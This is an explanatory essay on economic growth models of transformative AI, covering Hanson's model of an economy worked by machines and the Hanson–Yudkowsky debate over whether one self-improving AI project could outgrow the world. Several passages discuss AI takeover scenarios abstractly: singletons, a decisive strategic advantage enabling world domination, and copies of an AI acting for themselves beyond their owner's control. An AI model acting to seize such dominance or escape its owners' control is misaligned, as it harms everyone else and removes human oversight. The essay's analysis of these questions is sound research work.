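# Economic growth models of transformative AI: one dominant system or many competing ones

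## What growth models measure, and what "one dominant system" could mean

Growth economics studies why the total output of a country or the world rises and how fast it can rise. Economists and AI forecasters have used its models to work out what would happen to output if machines did most work and most research, and they call AI of that kind transformative. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the term an exact economic meaning: machines substitute for workers so closely that building more machines can drive growth on its own.

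Models of this type project the path of total output, regardless of who owns it. There is a separate dispute about whether one AI system, one company, one country or many rivals would control that output. People often combine the two subjects by arguing that growth will become so fast that whoever starts first ends up with nearly everything. Whether fast growth in total output implies a single winner depends partly on what the models count and partly on what "winner" means.

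### Output and its inputs

A growth model combines inputs to produce output, which represents a country's gross domestic product or gross world product. The usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour and the level of technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, separates endogenous inputs, whose growth the model explains, from exogenous ones, which the modeller takes from outside the model. Labour is exogenous if a forecaster takes the future workforce from United Nations population projections. Capital is normally endogenous, because people invest part of each year's output in new machines.

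A widely used production function, the rule that turns inputs into output, is

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the productivity of labour. A rise in A has the same effect on output as the same percentage rise in the number of workers, so *Lecture notes in macroeconomics* (Groth, 2017) calls such progress labour-augmenting. The exponent α lies between zero and one and, in a competitive market, equals the share of income that goes to owners of capital, currently about a third.

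With α = 1/3, A = 1, 8 units of capital and 27 workers, output is 8^(1/3) × 27^(2/3) = 2 × 9 = 18. Doubling only the capital raises output to 22.7, a gain of 26 percent, and doubling output this way would take eight times the capital. Doubling both capital and workers raises output to 36. Each machine added to a fixed workforce therefore adds less output than the one before, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. In the standard account, long-run growth in output per person comes from A.

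AI enters this equation through L. If machines can do what the 27 workers do, investment can raise both terms, and the diminishing returns to capital may disappear. How completely they disappear depends on bottlenecks, the tasks that machines still cannot do.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

An economy that grows exponentially adds the same percentage every year. Under superexponential growth the percentage itself keeps rising. One equation covers both cases, and also growth that slows down:

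dy/dt = y^(1−β)

The variable y can be anything that contributes to its own increase, such as output or the quality of AI software. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of y^(−β), so everything turns on the sign of β. With β above zero, each gain makes the next percentage gain harder and the growth rate falls. With β equal to zero the rate is constant. With β below zero the rate climbs as y climbs. Starting from y = 1, the three cases separate as follows:

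| Time | β = 1/2 | β = 0 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The infinity comes from shrinking doubling times. With β = −1/2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into two units of time. No real economy produces an infinite quantity of anything, so some limit missing from the equation, such as energy or materials, must have slowed growth by that date.

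Historical data support two of these curves. According to Davidson, annual growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, which is a superexponential pattern. A curve that the researcher David Roodman fitted to this record reaches infinity by 2047. Yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for about 150 years. In Davidson's explanation, more ideas once led to more output, which led to more people and so to more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems could restart the loop by taking the place of additional people. The early figures are far less reliable than the modern ones, and Davidson gives them less weight when predicting the near future.

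Explosive growth is different from superexponential growth. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times recent rates. Output doubles in 23 years at 3 percent growth and in under three years at 30 percent. Constant growth of 40 percent a year would be explosive but only exponential. World output grew superexponentially between 5000 BCE and 1400, but very slowly.

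For research, economists add a term for effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models software quality A with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is research effort and λ measures how much extra effort helps. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find. While humans do the research, effort grows slowly and progress depends on adding researchers; economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. E then rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. One calculation in the paper puts the difference at 0.39, so that software must double about 8.5 times before its growth rate has risen tenfold. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the paper's starting figure, those doublings would take about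 seventeen months. A negative difference would make the same fully automated research slow down.

The A in this equation is a single number. It takes the same value whether one laboratory holds the best software or fifty do.

### Why the total does not fix the shares

Suppose that an economy has n firms with the same technology, and that firm i has a fraction s_i of all capital and the same fraction of all labour. Then

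Y_i = (s_i K)^α (A s_i L)^(1−α) = s_i K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Y_1 + … + Y_n = (s_1 + … + s_n) K^α (AL)^(1−α) = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

The exponents α and 1−α add up to one, so each firm's fraction factors out as a multiplier. The fractions also add up to one, so total output doesn't depend on how production is divided among firms. In the example above, output is 18 whether one firm produces everything, a thousand firms produce 0.018 each, or one firm produces 17 and 999 small firms produce the remaining 1 between them.

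This result follows from constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Groth proves it for every production function with this property, and points out that the size of each firm remains indeterminate. Reed College's teaching handout *Daily Problem #1* (2020) goes further, stating that an aggregate production function exists only if the distribution of inputs and output among firms "does not matter". Writing the equation therefore requires leaving out ownership, so nobody can infer ownership from its results.

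Growth models do describe how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. In the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek examine, machines can replace workers perfectly, and output is the sum of what each produces. As machines accumulate, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Owners of capital then receive almost all income, but they could be one firm or a hundred million shareholders.

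Real firms differ in productivity, and even small differences can have large effects. In *Heterogeneous firms*, a chapter of a graduate textbook, Mukoyama considers firms that make the same product with unequal productivity. If returns to scale are constant, the most productive firm takes over all production, unless several firms tie for most productive. Many unequal firms can coexist only if returns diminish within each firm, so that doubling a firm's inputs less than doubles its output. Mukoyama writes a firm's output as its productivity a_i times its inputs raised to a power γ below one. A firm that maximises profit then grows to a size proportional to a_i^(1/(1−γ)). With γ at 0.5, a firm twice as productive as its rival becomes four times as large. With γ at 0.9, it becomes 1,024 times as large. In either case, the economy has an aggregate production function, with one productivity term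 that combines all the differences between firms.

Anyone who wants to predict shares therefore needs to know what limits a firm's size and whether rivals can copy what makes the leader productive. Groth mentions coordination difficulties and fixed inputs, such as a building site, as limits on size. But the cheapest scale of production may be so large that the market has room for only a few producers. An AI model that costs a great deal to train and very little to copy partly fits this description.

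Groth distinguishes a tractor, which benefits one farmer, from an idea, which any number of people can use at once. Economists therefore call ideas nonrival. But patents or secrecy can still prevent other firms from using an idea. Whether an advance raises everyone's productivity or only its inventor's depends on diffusion, the spread of technology from its developers to others.

### Four candidates for "one system"

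In arguments about AI, "one system" sometimes means a single trained model, such as one version of a commercial chatbot. Thousands of companies may rent that model. It could do most of the world's work while those companies continued to compete and earn separate profits.

"One dominant system" can also mean many running copies of one model. A million copies that each do a worker's job add a million to L, the labor term in the production function. If one company owns them all, they are economically part of a single firm, though engineers may reasonably call them a multi-agent system. The company sets their tasks, keeps what they produce and can switch any of them off. No copy owns property that it could use to bargain or start a rival business, and if two copies underbid each other for a contract, their owner bears the loss.

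Ownership determines the number of actors only while the owner stays in control. If the copies could act for themselves, the number would depend on their goals and how well they cooperated. The undated essay *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals would coordinate well enough to count as one agent. This is plausible for identical copies, but copies with different instructions and information could still work against each other.

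A third candidate is a company, and a fourth is a country or a bloc of allied countries. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies. Its title refers to a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage over the follower. A country could gain such a lead while a dozen companies competed within it, so evidence that one bloc would win is not evidence that one company would, let alone one AI.

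### Economic weight and political control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for one of the strongest forms of dominance. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, so a world with millions of separate firms and AI systems could still be a singleton if one authority stood above them all.

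A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Such a lead need not produce a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it. Bostrom also allows for singletons that arise without conquest, for instance through the spread of shared values or broad support for a common authority.

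Neither term refers to a share of output. In the discussion of Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant argued that a project could gain a decisive advantage without controlling more than half of the world economy, because superiority over a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the major powers, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm without military force would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He did allow that if the kind of resource that matters changed suddenly, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01 percent to 90 percent as those resources were revalued. Neither participant offered measurements, but their arguments show that a forecast of market share is not enough to predict who would hold power.

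### Speed, continuity and locality

People who disagree about an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, often have different properties in mind. Bostrom's book classifies takeoff speed by duration, from minutes or days for a fast takeoff to decades or centuries for a slow one, while economists look at growth rates. These measures can differ, since an AI system might improve greatly in a week but have no visible effect on output until customers use it.

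A takeoff is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that each step follows from the trend before it. Continuous growth can be extremely fast. The path with β = −1/2 in the table above rises from 16 to 400 in a fifth of the period without a jump. Slow growth can also contain a jump. For example, one invention might raise output by half overnight, after which growth returns to 2 percent.

Locality describes whether one project pulls far ahead of everyone else (a local takeoff) or the whole economy accelerates together (a global one). According to *Paths to singleton*, much depends on what developers do with their advances. If selling or licensing each new algorithm is most profitable, any buyer with enough capital can keep pace, and power stays spread among several actors. If the most valuable advances stay inside the project that made them, the leader can have its AI improve itself and may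 build a lead that nobody can close. Secrecy might not be enough to secure that lead, because wealthy rivals can use an AI that the project rents out to build their own, and followers who know that a method works can often reproduce it faster than the leader finds the next one.

The speed of world growth does not by itself determine whether one company or country comes to dominate. If every company and country doubled its output each year, world growth would be 100 percent and no share would change. But if a company started with 1 percent of world output and grew at 10 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, it would pass half of the total after about seventy years, and world growth would never reach 10 percent.

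The remaining question is whether the processes that would make total output grow very fast would also concentrate it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) traces explosive growth to feedback loops: advances in one field of research speed up others, and higher output pays for more research. Rivals can grow together if those loops run through the whole economy by way of trade, hiring and published results. But if one owner can keep a loop to itself, that owner's growth depends mainly on its own past growth, and its share of total output can approach 100%.

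## Hanson's model of an economy worked by machines

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first written in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to output, wages and population if computers became cheap and capable enough to do most human work. In the main model, growth becomes about ten times faster, even though Hanson assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace, so AI does not speed up research or improve itself.

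### Jobs that machines assist and jobs that they take

All the jobs in the model complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. But within any single job, machines and people are substitutes. Computers can therefore raise the demand for human work in general while replacing people in one job after another.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular account in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictures jobs as a landscape, highest where people have the greatest advantage over machines, and cheaper, better machines as a rising sea. In the 1920s, machine-built cars raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. So far the gains to other workers have mostly outweighed such losses. That could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small improvement in machines would let them take over many jobs at once. Hanson expects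 such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are computer simulations of human brains, since these would be about as good as people at most tasks.

### The growth rate, step by step

The simplest version of the model replaces the shoreline with a sudden switch. Computers only assist people until they become cheap enough to fill any human job. Output is

Y = A L^a K^b M^c

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. L is the sum of human labour H and machine labour U. While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and U is zero.

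The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. Hanson assumes that investors require a constant rate of return, so they add ordinary capital as fast as output grows, and K grows at g. Computers also become cheaper at a rate d. Investors therefore buy them faster, and M grows at g + d. Human labour grows with population, at a rate h. Writing t for the growth rate of A and solving for g gives

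Before machine workers: g = (t + a h + c d) / (1 − b − c)

Once machine workers are worth buying, labour is one more thing that investors can order from a computer factory. L then also grows at g + d, and human population growth drops out:

After: g = (t + (a + c) d) / (1 − a − b − c)

Hanson sets a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent. The first formula gives a growth rate of 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and the second gives 0.1036/0.23, or 45 percent. The second rate is explosive by Davidson's definition, though the growth is only exponential.

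Different assumptions in the same formulas give very different results. The last two rows below are new calculations with slower falls in computer prices.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers only | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep some jobs (labour exponent 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
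| Machines can do every job, computer prices stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

If computer prices stayed constant, an economy of human workers would grow at 2.9 percent, and machine workers would raise that rate by about half. The rest of the tenfold speed-up depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years while computers become the main input to the world economy.

Hanson calls these parameter choices conservative, and in one respect they are, because the exponents add up to 0.77, so returns to scale diminish. With constant returns to scale, which growth theorists often prefer, the denominator of the second formula would be zero and no steady growth rate would exist. In a variation of the model, technology improves with accumulated production, and Hanson chooses the learning rates to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering the exponent on human labour from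 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive can't give a reliable number, so Hanson has good reason to rely on the version with fixed technological progress.

### Wages and the machine population

Before the switch, wages rise with output per person, by about 2.8 percent a year. Afterwards, employers don't need to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years.

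Machine labour grows at g + d, about 80 percent a year, and doubles roughly every ten months. Output takes 18 months to double, so output per worker and consumption per machine both fall. Hanson compares this to the theory of Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until incomes fall to the minimum needed to survive. Machines may have a lower minimum than people. In the IEEE Spectrum account, a machine's pay might just cover rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power, spare parts and a network connection.

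People could still become rich as owners of capital. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, income per person rises almost as fast as output. People who own no capital would have only their wages, which would fall unless customers still wanted some services from humans. In the table's third case, people keep some jobs for this reason, and their wages again rise with world output.

In a second version of the model, Hanson ranks jobs by the human advantage and lets computers take them over gradually. If computers do a fraction x of the jobs and people are z times as productive as a computer in the job at the border, then

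M/H = z × x/(1 − x)

Suppose that z triples between the job a quarter of the way up the ranking and the job three quarters of the way up. For computers to advance from the first to the second, x/(1 − x) must rise ninefold, so computer labour per person must rise 27-fold. Falling prices contribute a factor of 4 over four years, and spreading computers over three times as many jobs contributes a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 2.25 requires output per person to grow by about 22 percent a year. Computers could then go from a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, but this assumes that growth is already very fast during the changeover. A third version of the model separates hardware, software and education from other capital and gives similar results for growth and wages.

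### Competition as an assumption

In Hanson's model, each worker, human or machine, earns the value of what one more such worker would produce, as in a market where no employer or supplier is large enough to set the price. Investors add machine workers until the machines earn no more than other computers of the same cost. This holds whether a machine has an owner or works independently to repay the loan that financed it. Every buyer pays the same price for computers and has access to the same technology, so no company can keep a better machine to itself.

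If one company instead owned all the machines capable of replacing people, it could raise its profits by supplying fewer of them, which would keep machine wages above cost. Total output would be lower. But if the company held machine wages at a constant multiple of machine cost, L would still grow at g + d, and the growth rate would still be 45 percent, the same as with many competing investors.

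The size of the machine population also doesn't determine whether one system dominates or many compete, since the machines could belong to one firm or to many. In the IEEE Spectrum account, Hanson expects strong winner-take-all effects among machine minds because investors would copy the most productive few, so trillions of workers might descend from a handful of originals.

### Slow and fast growth

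A few months before announcing this model, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, took a more cautious view of what any one technology could do for growth. People who expect to be richer later want a higher return before they will postpone spending. In the essay, investors demand a return equal to p + g, where p is their discount rate, about 3 percent a year, and g is now the growth of consumption per person. They receive only a fraction i of what their projects yield, because other people copy the improvements. If q is the full yield of a project, then iq = p + g. Total growth, g plus population growth n, equals sq, where s is the share of capital used to make more capital. Together these equations give

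q = (p − n) / (i − s)

With population growth of 1.4 percent and i at one half, reinvesting 34 percent of capital requires a yield of 10 percent and produces total growth of 3.4 percent, which was Hanson's estimate for 1995. Reinvesting 49 percent would require a yield of 160 percent and produce growth of 78 percent. These are the essay's slow and fast modes. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more. In the fast mode, saving is near its limit, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

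The required yield applies to the worst project that still attracts money, so a technology must improve nearly every kind of investment to bring on the fast mode. Even free electricity generation would have little effect at first, since most of what consumers pay for is transmission. Hanson doubted that any single invention would be broad enough, but he thought all new technologies together might be by about 2150. He got this date by extending the historical rise in saving. When Nick Bostrom objected that this trend rested on only three usable data points, Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic.

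Of everything Hanson considers, machines that replace workers come closest to meeting the condition. According to the IEEE Spectrum account, wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which accounts for less than a tenth of US output.

The essay also assumes open competition for new opportunities, in which investors race to be first and the race uses up any return above the market rate. In his comments, Bostrom questioned whether many competing agents would remain after a period of explosive growth. Hanson was "relatively confident" that they would, because he doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to more advanced ones. His reason is about how technology develops, which the essay's equations don't cover.

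### Foraging, farming, industry and the next mode

Hanson also argues separately for fast growth without relying on a theory of machines. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three periods of exponential growth, and each transition between them can be sharp or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed compared with the previous mode |
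|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

He also counts an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging was about 150 times as fast. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the change is much less certain. It should come in 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, or should already have come in 1976 or 1996, depending on which feature of past modes repeats.

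The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of anything from 18 days to four years. Hanson's own summaries have varied too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the growth-modes paper, he concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he wrote of a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, followed by doublings every few months or faster.

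As a check, Hanson refitted both curves using only data up to 1900. The four-part sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred curve predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. But industry was well under way by 1900, so this tested whether a known mode would continue, while the forecast is about the arrival of an unknown one. A harder test is to imagine a forecaster before the industrial revolution who knew only that farming had grown 246 times as fast as foraging. If the forecaster had assumed that the next jump would be just as large, the predicted doubling time would have been 3.7 years. The fitted value is 6.3 years, and the world economy in the late twentieth century took about 15, so the prediction would have been off by a factor of two to four, which is respectable for a forecast from one precedent.

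The preferred curve fits events since 2000 less well. At the crossover in 2020, its growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5 percent a year. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out to 3.7 percent a year. An early version of the growth-modes forecast, which Hanson cites in the machine-intelligence paper, had a median prediction that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, but this didn't happen.

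The evidence for the distant past is also weak. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson relies on two population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million people 750,000 years ago. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he cited archaeological finds of gradual change before farming as support for smooth transitions between growth modes, but admitted that the early data are poor.

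Roodman also points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the process behind industry was already growing among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become visible. A sector that doubled every 15 years and led the world economy in 1903 would have been about 10^38 times smaller in the year 1, far less than one person's income. Hanson suggests a more believable mechanism, in which a new mode can't begin until the economy reaches some minimum size or level of technology.

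In Roodman's model, growth accelerates with the size of the economy, subject to random shocks, and there are no separate growth modes. Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, thinks the same history could fit either this account or one with separate modes. More elaborate statistics may not show which is right. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

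### Whether a few transitions can support a forecast

Even with perfect data, the argument might not work. In 2005 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told Hanson that forecasting from past cases requires many cases produced by much the same process. He developed the point in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A student who has finished several assignments one day before the deadline will probably do so again, because the same habits produce each result. Self-improving AI has no such record. Hanson compares it with farming and industry, but someone else could compare it with the origin of life and reach a far more extreme forecast. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and would rather reason from causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

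Liron Shapira, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), asks what rule of inference the extrapolation follows. Shapira gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. Nobody would estimate the chance of human extinction from the usual length of economic transitions. We know the trend is irrelevant in this case only because we have thought about what bombs do. If we need a causal analysis to know when the trend applies, it's unclear what the trend adds.

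Hanson has answered critics in several places. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that even a crude comparison with other cases usually improves on detailed reasoning about a special case, because such reasoning is so often wrong. Hanson complained in a reply to Shapira that the critics offer no other basis for estimating rates of change.

That last reply has some force, because the usual expectation of steady growth is also an extrapolation, and from a single growth mode. But it doesn't supply the missing rule. Hanson's machine-intelligence paper offers a better defence because it relies less on the historical record. It derives its growth rate from a production function, whose inputs economists can measure and dispute, and uses history only to answer the objection that 45 percent growth is too strange to consider. For that purpose, it's enough that growth has sped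 up a hundredfold before, and the next jump needn't be the same size. A doubling time of two weeks does require jumps of similar size, and Hanson offers no mechanism that would produce them, so it deserves much less confidence than the model's 18 months.

Unlike the production function, the historical argument includes a faster-growing part of the economy inside a slower one. A new sector that started at a thousandth of the old one's size and doubled every month would catch up in ten months. Farming overtook foraging in a similar way, though far more slowly. A few of the world's roughly four million foragers settled down, and their descendants soon made up most of the human population. Those farmers lived in many separate communities, and Hanson stresses that in each past transition large parts of the world began growing faster together. He expects the same of AI, because one venture could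 outgrow all its rivals only if they were kept from using the key innovation. His long debate with Yudkowsky was mainly about whether a single project could keep the innovation from its rivals.

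## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: can one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about what Yudkowsky called "foom", a sudden rise of one AI from modest ability to far beyond everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. The motion in the live debate was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than first movers in farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, by 45 votes to 40 beforehand, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when twenty fewer people had an opinion.

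Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that growth could become very fast. Hanson said so in his closing remarks in 2011 and added, "The issue is, how local will it be?"

Hanson and Yudkowsky were also talking about different kinds of growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. Hanson's 1998 model describes a speedup, since its machine workers are numerous but no smarter than people. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design a more capable machine, which can then design a better one still. Hanson's growth rate of 45 percent is therefore not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

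For one project to outgrow the world in this way, five claims need to hold:

1. AI can improve AI, and can keep doing so.
2. This feedback is much stronger inside the leading project than outside it.
3. A few large innovations matter more than many small ones.
4. The project can keep its innovations from its rivals.
5. The project can grow without trading with the rest of the world.

Hanson began with a test case, an imaginary company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the best tools to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. By the early 1970s it had lost most of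 its funding, and it dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do better.

### Self-improvement that keeps going

Yudkowsky answers that, in the past, whatever made the improvements stayed much the same itself. Natural selection produced brains, but they didn't redesign the process that made them. Scientists have produced better theories and instruments with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that rewrote its own software would be improving the thing that makes the improvements, which Yudkowsky compares to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of collecting the same payment each year.

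How far an AI's self-improvement goes depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls this number k, a term from nuclear physics for how many new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. If k is one half, a single improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds two. If k is above one, each round produces more improvements than the last.

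Delays matter as much as k. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without those late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI can rewrite its code or rent more computers at once, whereas building new chip factories takes years.

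Yudkowsky expects self-improvement either to die out quickly or to explode. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. He argues that moderate growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But in the equation dy/dt = y^(1−β), the percentage growth rate falls without reaching zero for every positive β, so gradual growth doesn't need a finely tuned β. With β at 0.1, y rises from 1 to about 1,000 in ten units of time, while its percentage growth rate only halves.

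Yudkowsky has a better argument about speed. A two-gigahertz processor takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. People can only keep up with changes that take between those two numbers of steps, and there's no particular reason for an AI's progress to fall in that range.

His main evidence that returns hold up comes from evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He expects engineers to improve intelligence more easily than blind mutation did, because they can plan ahead. He also thinks human reasoning has so many visible flaws that an AI could go well past our level just by correcting them.

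Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to build a car. He added that economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that these feedback loops usually add up to steady exponential growth. A model that keeps two such factors and omits everything that slows them down will predict an explosion too easily. Later estimates of the returns to software research are more direct evidence on this question than fossils or economic history.

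Hanson also questioned the scale of the claim. If the world has the capacity of about ten billion people, a machine at the level of one person would have to grow ten-billion-fold to overpower it, which takes 33 doublings relative to everyone else. To finish in a week, it would have to double every five hours. To finish in two years, which Yudkowsky said would still support his argument, it would have to double every 22 days. Yudkowsky replied that a hundredfold to millionfold improvement might be enough for the AI to develop nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), which would then supply the rest of the growth.

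### Feedback inside and outside the project

If one project can use AI for AI research, its rivals can too. Hanson made this argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A graph in the book shows one system's ability rising past that of a single person and then that of all humanity, while the other two stay flat. Hanson inferred that the project must be sharing nothing and that everyone else's tools must be barely improving. He asked how a small project could innovate so much faster than a world that is already trying as hard as it can. Better software makes it easier to write more software, both inside and outside the project. If the feedback is nearly as strong outside, the whole world speeds up and the project's share hardly changes. Hanson complained that Bostrom had assumed, without arguing for it, that a local explosion was likely enough to analyse.

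Yudkowsky answers that one project might find a basic improvement that lifts its k above one while its rivals are still below. Even a small lead could then grow very large. He uses two comparisons to show when a lead grows. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries already had. Early humans, however, pulled further ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees couldn't acquire human genes. He expects AI projects to be more like humans and chimpanzees than like China and Australia.

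A lead can also matter more when everything moves faster. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, researchers simulated from scans of human brains run at 10,000 times human speed, so they do almost a year of work in fifty minutes. Suppose two projects both double their ability every ten minutes and one is fifty minutes ahead. The leader is always five doublings ahead, so it is 32 times as capable as the follower and has 97 percent of their combined ability. If they doubled once a year, a fifty-minute lead would make no noticeable difference. Fast growth can therefore concentrate ability even when rivals grow at the same rate, unless the time they need to catch up shrinks too.

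Hanson, who later wrote a book about an economy of simulated people (*The Age of Em*), accepts something close to this for brain simulations. A simulation that almost works is of little use, so whoever solves the last problem could gain a great deal at once. If computers were already cheap by then, that group might become enormously rich. Hanson sees no similar final step for ordinary AI software, which is useful long before it can do everything.

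### A few large insights or many small ones

Economists call progress lumpy if a few large advances account for most of it. In lumpy fields, whoever finds the next large advance can jump ahead. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that make competitors' results more unequal, including unequal resources, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and past wins that make future wins easier. Leaks of information and shared standards have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added one more, the speed at which a competitor can use its output to make further progress.

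By 2011, Hanson thought the main question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were. Yudkowsky thought about ten insights might separate existing AI from human-level AI, and perhaps only one or two very important ones. He again cited how far humans are ahead of chimpanzees, whose brains have most of the same parts. He added that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a general ability behind them all.

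Hanson had other explanations. Humans may have pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there's enough of it. Performance may be correlated across tasks because all tasks use many of the same parts of the brain. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Hanson thought this explained Engelbart's failure, because Engelbart had the key ideas, but useful tools also need thousands of refinements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

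In 2014 Hanson applied this to intelligence itself. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. This person might picture industry as a single object that a blacksmith could forge and wave about in the town square.

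AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying human games, revived the dispute. Yudkowsky saw it as strong evidence for his side because the program played better without centuries of human expertise. Hanson answered that one large advance is weak evidence of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how large earthquakes usually are, and that two in a row would have impressed him more.

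Hanson then proposed a test based on citations. In most fields, citation counts have almost the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be spread more unequally than in other fields, and he predicted that they wouldn't be. But he admitted that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, in which case the test would miss the difference.

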